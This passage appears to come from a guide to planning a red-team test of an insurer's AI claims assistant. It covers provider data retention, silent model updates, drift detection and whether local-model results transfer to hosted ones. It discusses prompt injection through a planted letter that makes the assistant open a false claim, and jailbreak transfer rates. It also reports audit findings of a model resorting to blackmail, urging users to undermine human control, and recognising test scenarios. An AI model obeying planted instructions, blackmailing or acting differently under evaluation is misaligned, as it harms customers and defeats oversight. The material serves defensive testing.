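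In the insurer's design, the application holds the documents and opens the claims, so a stranger who reached only the model server couldn't fetch a customer's file through it. He could still use the insurer's computing power for free and practise attacks on the exact model without going through the application's login or filters. If the server keeps logs of customers' conversations, he might try to get those too.

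The testers should try to reach the model server from the public internet and from an ordinary office computer. They should check whether it requires credentials, whether someone who can send it questions can also replace the model, whether its software has known flaws, and who can read its logs. SentinelLABS recommends the same authentication, monitoring and network controls for such servers as for any other system that outsiders can reach.

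### What reaches the provider?

The provider of a hosted model receives all the text that the insurer's application assembles for each question, including passages from the customer's file and the testers' attacks. A successful attack is confidential too, because anyone who reads it learns how to make the assistant open a false claim.

The provider can inspect this text while handling the request and may also store it afterwards. A zero data retention agreement mainly affects storage. In *API and data retention*, Anthropic promises not to store prompts or responses at rest after returning the answer. But its computers must still process the prompt to answer it, and a classifier can scan it at the same time. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, real-time classifiers and account enforcement still apply to all traffic under zero retention. Anthropic also keeps the classifiers' results,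 and may store inputs and outputs where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. Testers with such an agreement can therefore still have a request blocked or lose their account.

Providers usually keep some data by default. OpenAI removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep them. Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero retention, and some features may still store data even with that approval. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days on the models it designates as covered, including Fable 5.2, even if the customer buys them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. For its other models, the customer's existing settings apply.

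These rules changed several times in 2026. Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention requirement with Fable 5 in June, overriding earlier zero-retention agreements. Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that businesses objected and Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system to detect misuse across several interactions while keeping zero retention. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal.

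Anthropic followed in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which can keep the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. Eligible customers can have zero retention on Fable models while they wait for it. The new system sends warnings about suspicious activity to the customer's staff, so the insurer could also run the attacks without telling those staff and see whether they respond.

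Before the test, the insurer should get written answers to the questions Willing suggests for buyers. These include whether the provider keeps metadata and safety signals as well as prompts, whether any person can read the content, who holds the encryption keys, and which countries' authorities could get access. If the provider stores nothing, the insurer must keep its own full record of the test, because it won't be able to get a missing transcript from the provider later.

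### When is invented data enough?

Invented customer files, like those in the insurer's target record, solve the main privacy problem in tests of access or behaviour, such as whether one customer can see another's file or whether a planted letter can open a claim. If the data never described a real person, leaking it harms nobody's privacy.

Invented data is less useful when a failure depends on how untidy real records are. A scanned letter may have a coffee stain across the policy number, or a file may contain 20 years of contradictory notes. Testers can imitate the problems they know about, but they won't think of them all. The insurer could instead test with real records on a self-hosted model inside its own network, with strict limits on who sees the results. Removing names from the records may not be enough to hide people's identities, because an unusual accident can identify the person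 who had it.

The system prompt and internal documents can be confidential too, even if every customer is fictional. If the prompt contains a sensitive figure, such as the threshold for fraud checks, the testers should replace it with another before sending the prompt to a provider. They also need to check their own tools, because a testing program that scores the answers with a hosted AI model sends the insurer's data to an outside company even if the target model runs locally.

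## Will the target stay the same during and after the test?

The insurer's test ends on 18 December, but the launch isn't until February. The results help the head of claims only if the model that answers customers in February behaves like the one the testers attacked. A provider can change a hosted model during the test, or between the test and the launch, without changing its name.

### How a model changes under one name

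An alias is the simplest case, because the provider can point it at a newer version. Abraham and Bucknall traced the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Software that called that name throughout would have moved to each new version without any change to its code.

A snapshot name is safer, but it keeps only the weights the same. The provider can still change its filters, its hidden instructions, or the machines and software that run the model. Abraham and Bucknall call any such change a silent update if it materially affects what users get and the provider doesn't disclose it.

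Some changes are accidents or sabotage. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes three bugs that degraded Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 without any change to the API, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI's Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt three times in 2025, and that xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents.

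An older, much-cited study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. Chishti and colleagues cite the study's coding results as an example of a model changing without a new version. But the study compared two openly different versions, so it shows how much an update can shift results and is not evidence that OpenAI hid one.

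### Why temperature 0 and a seed don't freeze the model

At temperature 0, the sampling software always takes the token with the highest score. A seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random draws at higher temperatures. Either setting can reduce the variation between answers from one version of a model, but the provider can still replace that version.

Commercial services don't guarantee identical answers even from an unchanged model. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies the varying size of that batch as the main cause of the variation that remains when random sampling is turned off. The batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers, which slightly changes the rounding errors. Suppose two tokens score 5.001 and 5.000 when the server is quiet, and 5.000 and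 5.001 when it is busy. The model then picks a different token and generates the rest of the answer from it.

OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* promises only a "best effort" at reproducible outputs. The API returns a fingerprint that changes when OpenAI updates the numerical configuration of its servers, which may happen a few times a year. If the seed, the settings and the fingerprint all match, the outputs will mostly be identical. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even then, particularly in long answers. The seed parameter may also be withdrawn. In a forum thread, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that OpenAI has marked it as deprecated in one API and left it out of another.

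How much the output varies depends on the prompt and the model. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), repeating the same prompt at temperature 0 produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for a small Llama model. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), a locally served model wrote byte-identical code in all 50 runs under two of the conditions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 produced six versions of one file. The versions differed in details such as variable names and spacing, and all passed the relevant check.

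This noise affects borderline attacks most. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that it hardly affects tokens whose probability is close to 0 or 1, but matters for those between about 0.2 and 0.8. If a token in that middle range decides whether the assistant obeys a planted letter, a failed replay is weak evidence that anything has changed. The insurer should run its attacks at the live assistant's temperature of 0.3 and compare success rates over many trials, since a single transcript may never be reproduced.

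### What can outsiders check?

Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard, published in August 2026, contains 29 questions about how well providers document changes after release. The average score for the nine providers was 16.4 out of 37. These counts matter most to a tester:

| What the provider offers | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Dated or otherwise versioned model names | 9 |
| A public changelog or release notes | 8 |
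| Documentation of a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 |
| A list of the snapshots its aliases currently point to | 2 |
| Notes that flag changes relevant to safety | 2 |
| A way for outsiders to trace an API response to the safety evaluation of the version that produced it | 0 |

A customer can therefore usually ask for a particular version, but has to trust the provider to serve it. Providers could let customers check. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so a tester can later confirm that she is getting the same one.

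One person did all the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence but didn't score the providers separately. The paper gives both three and four as the number of providers that document changes in a version's behaviour, an error that a second scorer might have caught. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a provider with a zero may still keep good records internally. The scorecard measures only disclosure, not how often models change.

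### How often do hosted models change?

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues measured this directly. Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer. A log probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so −0.7 means about 50%. Every hour, the researchers sent each model the letter "x", requested one token, and recorded the log probabilities. They compared averages because the values fluctuate even when nothing has changed.

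Here is an invented example with two requests a day and two possible tokens:

| Request | "Hello" | "Hi" |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, morning | −0.5 | −1.9 |
| Monday, evening | −0.7 | −2.1 |
| Tuesday, morning | −0.9 | −1.3 |
| Tuesday, evening | −1.1 | −1.5 |

The average for "Hello" moves from −0.6 to −1.0, a difference of 0.4. The average for "Hi" moves from −2.0 to −1.4, a difference of 0.6. The test statistic is the mean of these differences, 0.5.

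A permutation test checks whether chance could produce a difference this large by shuffling the requests between the two days and recalculating the statistic. There are six ways to divide four requests between the days, two to each. Two of them (the real division and the same one with the days swapped) give 0.5 and the others give less, so the p-value is 2/6, or about 0.33. With so few requests, this is no evidence of a change. In their laboratory tests, the researchers drew ten samples from each side, which allows 184,756 divisions, and could detect changes as small as a single step of further training.

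For live services, the researchers compared each set of 24 hourly samples with the next 24. They reported a change only if the statistic exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Over more than four months, they monitored 189 endpoints (each a model as served by one company) from ten providers and found 37 suspected changes.

The endpoints were observed for a combined 42.8 years, and each changed an average of 0.86 times a year. If changes arrive at a steady rate, an endpoint has about a 3% chance of changing during the insurer's twelve-day test and about a 58% chance over a full year.

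Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, mostly ones hosted by companies other than their developers, so a hosted model can change even though its published weights don't. The figure partly reflects which endpoints the researchers could monitor. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities, and neither Anthropic nor Google was among the ten providers. OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure and xAI together had three changes in about 11 years of observation, or 0.3 a year. The other seven providers, which chiefly serve open-weight models, had 34 in about 32 years, or 1.1 a year. The gap remains after adjusting for observation time, though much of it is due to OpenAI, whose 19 endpoints showed no changes.

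The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware. In one case, the text of the tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two wouldn't give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

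A follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), describes a method that does not need log probabilities. It uses "border inputs", short prompts for which two tokens are almost tied at temperature 0. Repeating such a prompt produces both answers, but after even a small change to the model, one of them usually disappears. The study monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The method covers many more services, but the endpoints were mostly cheap ones, so the rate of change it found may not apply to the expensive model an insurer might choose.

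### Two repeat studies

Monitoring shows that something changed, but not whether the change affects a test result. Two studies that repeated earlier experiments give an idea of how much can change, although each is a single case.

In October 2025, Kirgis and colleagues ran conversations about delusions with ChatGPT-5 through the API. They compared the results with those another team got in August using the same 14 opening prompts. Bad behaviour was about ten times as common as good behaviour in August, but by October good behaviour was more common by a similar factor. GPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same, so a difference in the teams' methods is less likely to explain the reversal.

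The evidence for a change is therefore fairly convincing. The researchers used "gpt-5-chat-latest", an alias that OpenAI documented as following whatever snapshot ChatGPT was using, so a new snapshot is the obvious explanation. Such a switch would not have broken any promise of stability. Still, anyone who tested in August and recorded the target as "GPT-5" would have had a badly misleading report by October.

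The GPT-4o case looks more alarming because it involves a dated snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) used GPT-4o to judge another model's answers. That model gradually favoured the styles of answer that won, and Liu measured how much its preferences from one kind of task affected another kind. The effect averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. Liu calls a silent update the only plausible explanation.

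There are other possible explanations. Liu reached the model through a third-party proxy, and when he repeated the experiment through a different service on 27 June, the effect returned. The first proxy might have served another model for a while. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that such services have a financial incentive to substitute a cheaper model. An exact zero in eight runs that involve random choices could also mean that the judge's verdicts weren't reaching the program. Liu observed a change in the results from one proxy and inferred the update at OpenAI. For comparison, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues had detected no change in the same snapshot on OpenAI's own API between June and December 2025.

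### Retirement and sudden withdrawal

Providers also remove models altogether. Google's Gemini endpoints changed twice during the design of *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), which tested whether models would try to persuade people of harmful things. The latest version of Gemini 2.5 Pro made such attempts far less often than the earlier versions, with drops of about 50 percentage points on topics such as committing physical violence. A result for one version can't be assumed to hold for its replacement, even within the same product.

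Retirement dates depend on who serves the model. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. The insurer should get the date from the company it pays, and avoid testing a snapshot that will be retired before or soon after the launch.

Some withdrawals are unscheduled. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July, so the insurer's entire twelve-day test would have fitted inside the gap.

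The rules of engagement should therefore cover what happens if the target becomes unavailable. The testers could finish the work that doesn't need the model, such as testing the claims software, and keep full transcripts of the attacks they have already run. They shouldn't switch to a similar model and add the results to the same tally. If the original model becomes available again, they should check that it still behaves as before, because the provider may have added safeguards in the meantime.

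### What a stored copy fixes

With a self-hosted model, the insurer can keep the weights, serving software, filter, system prompt and settings together, and run the same attacks on them a year later. It can use a hash to confirm that the files haven't changed. The provider can't retire this copy, and the insurer can install a fix and test the old and new versions side by side.

The stored copy may still answer differently from one run to the next. Changing the graphics chip or batch size shifts the probabilities slightly, as *Beyond Reproducibility* found. Some serving software can remove much of this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that keeps the calculation the same whatever the batch size and accepts a seed for each request, but runs about 34% slower on average. This mode would help a tester trace the cause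 of a failure. If the live assistant doesn't use it, its success rates should come from trials without it.

Keeping a copy of the model also doesn't stop the rest of the assistant from changing. New letters arrive in the document store every day, staff change permissions, and somebody may upgrade the live server but forget the test machine. Attackers also invent new methods, so an unchanged model that passed in December 2026 could fail in June 2027 because of an attack that nobody knew about during the test.

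### Control prompts for the insurer's test

The testers can check for changes in the hosted version by sending a fixed set of harmless prompts before, during and after the attacks. If the answers change, the target probably has too. Harmless prompts don't risk breaking the provider's rules, and the insurer can keep using them after the testers have left.

One set of questions goes directly to the model. Miao and colleagues used questions with a few permitted answers, such as picking a colour or a number from a list, because models have stable and distinctive preferences. Each audit used five such questions and 250 requests in total, and they compared the frequency of each answer with results from a trusted source. For the four models whose costs they analysed, an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents. The method reliably distinguishes one model from another, but the insurer may also want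 to detect smaller updates, so its testers could add a few border inputs.

The other set goes through the whole assistant. It might consist of 20 questions about invented policies, each asked five times, in a new conversation each time. Only some should lead to a claim. A few should mention theft or arson, since an overcautious filter might block those questions. The testers keep the documents and customer files fixed and record the most common answer to each question.

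Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, has useful advice on making such a check trustworthy:

- Compare two runs of the same unchanged model. Any difference between them is noise, and an alarm has to allow for it.
- Cause a change on purpose and see whether the controls detect it. The insurer could turn off its own filter or switch to an older snapshot.
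- Count questions, not answers. Five answers to one question aren't five independent pieces of evidence.
- If no change appears, state how large a change the controls could have missed.
- Keep the model's reasoning setting the same. Kaplan trained a small model on harmful medical advice, and its answers looked normal when it reasoned first, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose.

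The insurer's testers could run both sets twice on 4 December and twice more on the morning of the 7th, before the first attack, then every morning and evening until the 18th. That makes about 20 checks, and if each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 64%. A threshold of 1% is more practical for the model questions, and the testers would repeat a check that raised an alarm before drawing conclusions. For the assistant questions, if the runs before the test never differ from one another on more than one question out of 20, a difference on three would be a reasonable alarm.

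The rule for pausing could be:

1. Stop the attacks if either alarm goes off, if a control opens a claim that nobody asked for, or if the provider announces a change or returns a new version name or fingerprint.
2. Repeat the controls within an hour. Run them on the local model too, if there is one, because a shift in both points to a fault in the testers' own tools.
3. If the repeat is normal and there is no other sign of a change, record the alarm and resume.
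4. If the change persists, mark every attack since the last normal check as uncertain and ask the provider what happened. Then start a new target record, and report the results before and after the change separately.

With two checks a day, a change should put only about half a day's attacks in doubt. The testers should also alternate the conditions they want to compare. If they run all the filtered trials on Monday and all the unfiltered ones on Thursday, an update on Wednesday could look like an effect of the filter. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) similarly pairs runs on the same day and repeats the experiment on an open-weight model to rule out effects of the provider.

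Normal control results don't prove that nothing has changed. They may miss a fault that affects only some requests, and a provider could tighten a filter that reacts only to attacks. To detect a tightened filter, the testers can run the same block of planted-letter trials on the first and last days. An alarm doesn't show what caused it. Miao and colleagues found that a changed system prompt or setting could trigger an alarm even when the model was the same.

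### When to test again

The controls should keep running weekly after 18 December and once more on the morning of the launch. Chishti and colleagues suggest that a company write down the behaviour it needs, test each kind of risk separately, and block an update that falls below its thresholds. In their small trial on seven Claude models, code for databases and logins mostly stayed stable, but structured data often came out in the wrong format, a problem that one overall score could have hidden. The researchers chose their thresholds by intuition, and when one test passed one day and failed the next, they couldn't tell whether the cause was an update or ordinary randomness.

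A company can block an update only if it can choose when to adopt it. With a silent update, customers may already be using the new version when the controls detect a problem. The head of claims therefore needs something she can do immediately, such as switching off the claims tool.

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for disclosure or re-evaluation: a change in what the system can do, a measurable drift in its behaviour, and a change to one of its components. They designed these as duties for providers, but the insurer can turn them into rules for its own retests:

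| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The insurer moves to another model or snapshot, or the provider retires the old one | All the scenarios |
| The assistant gains a new power, such as approving small claims | The threat model, then every scenario that could reach that power |
| The controls show a lasting change with no known cause | Every attack that succeeded, and those that nearly did |
| Staff change the system prompt, the filter, the document search or a permission | The scenarios that depend on that part |
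| Staff upgrade the local model's serving software or hardware | The controls, then the attacks if the controls shift |
| Testers or researchers publish a relevant new attack | That attack, even if nothing in the assistant has changed |

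## Do results from a local model hold for a commercial one?

A stored local model won't change between December and February, and the insurer can attack it without asking a provider. Even if the insurer intends to launch on a hosted model, it may want to do most of its testing on a local stand-in. Whether the results apply to the launched assistant depends on what separates the two systems:

| Tested | Conclusion drawn about | Assumption |
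|---|---|---|
| A local model | A different, commercial model | Both models have the weakness that the attack exploits |
| Downloaded weights | The same weights on a company's servers | The company's software, settings and filters don't change the behaviour in question |
| A model by itself | A complete product | The software around the model neither stops the attack nor gives it new ways to do harm |

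One test can rely on several of these assumptions. For example, someone who attacks a bare open-weight model on a laptop and draws conclusions about an assistant built on Claude assumes both that the two models share a weakness and that the software around the assistant makes no difference.

### From one model to another

The evidence closest to the case of the insurer's planted letter comes from a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models through text in an email, web page or code file that the model would read. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model took a specified harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for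 Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The organisers then tried successful attacks on the other models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, helped analyse the results. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, "but not the other way around". Some of this transfer may be an artefact of the competition, since participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next.

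Open-weight models are usually less robust than proprietary ones, which is a problem when a local model stands in for a commercial one. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports a median violation rate of 72.8% for 46 open-weight models and 23.7% for 26 proprietary ones. The gap can remain even when both models come from the same developer. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B was much easier to attack than all the proprietary models tested, including OpenAI's own GPT-5.2.

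Other studies counted how often particular failures recurred:

- *JailBound* (2026) took failures found on Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and tried them elsewhere. On a group of smaller Qwen and Llama models, between 24% and 50% recurred. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were in the lowest range of all the targets, with Google's Gemini models in between.
- *Usability as a Weapon* (2026) tested whether pressure from a user's other requirements leads models to write insecure code. It compared four models on 33 cases that all of them had handled securely without that pressure. For one type of pressure, 61% of the failures found on a Gemini model recurred on GPT-5.2, though most pairs of models were between 25% and 45%. For another type, failures found on DeepSeek-V3.2 recurred only 5% to 16% of the time.
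- *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) points the other way. Its attacks, developed on an open-weight model, transferred to closed frontier models "at high rates". Among open-weight models, attacks found on a 70-billion-parameter model succeeded 92% of the time on an 8-billion one when allowed four tries, but attacks found on weaker models didn't necessarily work on stronger ones.

These rates come from different kinds of failure and different rules for counting success, so averaging them would be meaningless. Still, they suggest that the insurer's stand-in should be the most robust open-weight model the insurer can run. One candidate is GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. It also withstood more rounds of automated attack than the other open-weight models, though fewer than the closed American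 ones.

Testers should also avoid tuning an attack too closely to the local model. In *JailBound*, prompts chosen for doing the most damage to the original model transferred less well to every target than a set chosen another way, possibly because the first set exploited quirks of that model.

### What if an attack doesn't transfer?

If a letter that fools the local model has no effect on the hosted one, the testers know only that this wording failed in those trials. The hosted model may still have the weakness. The provider's filter may have recognised the wording, or the testers may have run too few trials. An attack that works in 12% of trials will fail ten times in a row about 28% of the time.

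An attacker who targets the insurer only needs his letter to work on the model the insurer uses, and he can keep rewriting it until it does. *Usability as a Weapon* makes the same point about an attack on a company's internal coding assistant. The testers should therefore spend a fixed amount of time adapting a local finding to the hosted model before they dismiss it.

Dziemian and colleagues also released 95 attacks that had worked against a Qwen model but hadn't transferred to any closed one. The organisers chose which attacks to release, so these 95 can't be used to estimate how often attacks transfer.

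A successful transfer is much easier to interpret, because the testers have seen the commercial model fail and no longer need the local result as evidence.

### From downloaded weights to a company's servers

The insurer might test a downloaded model and then rent the same model from a hosting company to avoid buying machines. The assistant may behave differently there, even though the weights have the same name.

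A commercial host may run a model at lower numerical precision, because storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 roughly halves the memory it needs. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared original and 8-bit versions of five models. On a set of mathematics problems, the 8-bit version of Llama-3-8B scored 15.2%, down from 20.4% for the original, while both versions of the 70-billion-parameter model scored 35.6%. The smaller model's 8-bit version got the same score in all four runs, which is odd at a temperature of 0.5, so the drop may not be entirely due to precision. The study measured mathematics and general knowledge, not resistance to attack.

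The serving software and hardware matter too. Cai and colleagues sent 100 ordinary queries to local copies of two models and to several companies' APIs, always choosing the most likely token. The outputs never matched exactly. Different wording doesn't necessarily change whether the assistant opens a false claim, but it means the insurer can't verify a host by comparing single transcripts.

Small differences in formatting can also affect results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt format that Z.ai recommends. The chat template is also worth checking, because a host may not use the one that came with the weights.

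Filters probably make the largest difference. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI in two set-ups. In one, Moonshot hosted the model with its own filter. In the other, Together AI served the official weights without a filter. These are some of the results:

| Behaviour | Moonshot, with filter | Together AI, no filter |
|---|---|---|
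| Resorts to blackmail in a fictional scenario | 4% | 22–26%, depending on the scoring |
| Tries to persuade a user to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |
| Appears to refuse harmless questions | 70% | 4% |

Most of the harmless questions in Moonshot's column got an empty reply, which Agarwal attributes to the filter. A tester who counted these replies as refusals by the model itself would conclude that Kimi K3 is extremely cautious.

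The first two rows are harder to interpret because reasoning was on at Moonshot and off at Together AI, so the better behaviour can't be attributed to the filter alone. Neither set-up ran on the tester's own machines, and one person carried out the audit. Still, the audit shows that two tests of "Kimi K3" can produce very different results.

### Is the host serving the model it names?

A host could also substitute a cheaper model. With a trustworthy local copy, the insurer can check for this. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose one method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*:

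1. Send a prompt to the host once and to the local copy 100 times.
2. Score each answer by how unexpected its tokens are according to the local copy.
3. Find where the host's score falls among the local ones. If it is higher than 30 of the 100, its rank is 0.30. (A random number settles ties.)
4. Repeat this for 100 prompts. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.
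5. Measure how uneven they are with the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i)²,

where r_i is the i-th smallest of the n ranks.

With four prompts, ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give a statistic of about 0.02, while ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give about 0.61 because the host's answers consistently rank near the top. The method reports a difference when identical models would produce a statistic at least as large as the observed one less than 5% of the time.

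Zhu and colleagues ran the test many times on real hosts. For a small Llama model, the test reported a difference from the local copy in 96% of runs at Nebius and 99% at Novita, but in only 9% when they moved the local model to another type of graphics chip. It reported no significant difference for a Gemma model at Nebius. For a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, an older test reported a difference every time because a space was missing at the start of each answer. When the researchers put the space back, the test no longer reported a difference.

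A positive result therefore doesn't prove that a host is cheating. A negative result is also inconclusive, because none of the methods reliably detected 8-bit versions of the Gemma and Mistral models. Zhu and colleagues used ordinary conversations, mathematics and coding tasks as prompts. A hosted model could pass a test with those prompts and still respond differently to a planted letter, so the insurer should also run some of its attack scenarios on both the local and hosted models.

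Dishonest hosts are harder to catch. Cai and colleagues found that one statistical test did no better than chance when a host substituted an 8-bit model for only 20% of requests. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much, since models can rarely identify their own size or precision and a system prompt can make them give another name.

A trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that can prove which software and weights it is running, could provide better evidence. In a trial by Cai and colleagues, using one reduced a busy server's output by about 3%. But the host has to offer it, and the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer. An audit against a local copy doesn't work for closed models such as Claude, because their weights can't be downloaded.

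### What did the government tests of Chinese models use?

Reports about the safety of DeepSeek or Kimi can mislead a buyer who doesn't know whether the testers used the weights or a hosted service. The main government tests differ in this respect:

- For DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, in a test published in September 2025, CAISI ran the weights itself, according to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The article seems to apply this to every model in the comparison, but it can't be true of GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights aren't public.
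- For Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI's summary doesn't specify. It refers to the DeepSeek report for its methods, which suggests that CAISI used the weights but doesn't settle the matter.
- For DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, CAISI (2026) ran the model on cloud machines with the developer's recommended settings.
- For Kimi K3 in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI (2026) published their results on the 23rd. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) gave the 27th as the date for the release of the weights, so the testers can't have used the public download. They mention that the "hosting setup" limited their tests but don't name the host.

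NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. If CAISI ran the weights itself, these figures are directly relevant to a company that plans to do the same, but they don't measure how DeepSeek's own service would respond, because that service may have filters that the download lacks.

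CAISI's GLM-5.2 report has the clearest warning that results might differ between local and hosted models, especially for security and safeguards. CAISI tested downloaded weights and didn't query Z.ai's API or any other host. In the security and safeguards tests, it left the public filters on for the American models and added none to the Chinese ones. This comparison is fair for someone choosing between a hosted American model and a self-hosted Chinese one, but it doesn't separate the effects of the filters from those of the models' training.

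The insurer could usefully copy CAISI's preparation. CAISI chose the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to rule out errors in its set-up. However, a matching science score doesn't guarantee that the local and commercial copies will refuse the same requests.

### From a model to a product

A test of a bare model can make the commercial product look more vulnerable than it is, because it leaves out the product's safeguards, including the provider's filter and account monitoring. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic banned accounts that had misused Claude, which it could do partly because it runs the model itself.

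The same test can also make the product look safer than it is, because the product's tools are missing. A model that only answers questions can't open a false claim, and it may also refuse more often in conversation than when it has tools. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious questions about hacking, but when CAISI gave it tools and ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software, it never refused. The tasks also sounded less malicious than the questions, so the tools may not be the only reason, but the refusals in conversation were still a poor guide to its behaviour as an agent.

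Both errors can occur in one experiment. Dziemian and colleagues showed participants the whole conversation and the exact action to aim for, which a real attacker would have to work out. But they allowed only one turn, so participants couldn't respond to the model's first answer and try again. The insurer can't assume errors like these cancel out.

A product test should also look realistic, because recent models often identify scenarios as possible tests. Agarwal read 100 of Kimi K3's responses to fictional scenarios, and all of them identified the scenario as a test. Fifty-three also named Anthropic, whose researchers had published similar scenarios. If a model behaves better when it detects a possible test, the results will be too optimistic. However, in the set-up without a filter, Kimi K3 flagged a possible test in 91% of the blackmail scenarios and still chose blackmail in about a quarter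 of them. The insurer should give its invented customers plausible names and histories on both targets. If only the local version has a customer called "Test User 1", that alone may make the two results differ.

### Check the stand-in before trusting it

The insurer can measure how well a local model represents the hosted one by running the same scenarios on both. Suppose the testers write 60 scenarios before they attack either target. They run each scenario 20 times on each target in the same week, in case the hosted model changes, and use the same documents, system prompt, tools and insurer's filter. A target fails a scenario if it violates the objective at least once. Here are some invented results:

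| | Hosted model fails | Hosted model passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model fails | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| Local model passes | 3 | 33 | 36 |
| Total | 12 | 48 | 60 |

The two models agree on 42 scenarios, or 70%. A useless stand-in that passed every scenario would agree with the hosted model on 48, or 80%, because the hosted model passes that many. The insurer should therefore look at the separate cells instead of the overall agreement rate.

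Testing the local model reveals nine of the hosted model's 12 failures, or 75%. With so few failures, the true figure could plausibly be between about 43% and 95%. Only nine of the local model's 24 failures recur on the hosted model. The local model fails 40% of the scenarios and the hosted one 20%, so the insurer would overstate the hosted model's failure rate by a factor of two if it quoted the local figure.

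Local results are still useful for deciding which attacks to try first on the hosted model. If the local model fails a scenario, the hosted model has a 38% chance of failing it too, compared with 8% if the local model passes.

They should then read the transcripts in the two cells where the models' results differ. For the 15 failures that occurred only locally, they need to find out whether the hosted model ignored the attack or a filter returned an empty answer. They can try adapting these attacks before concluding that the hosted model resists them.

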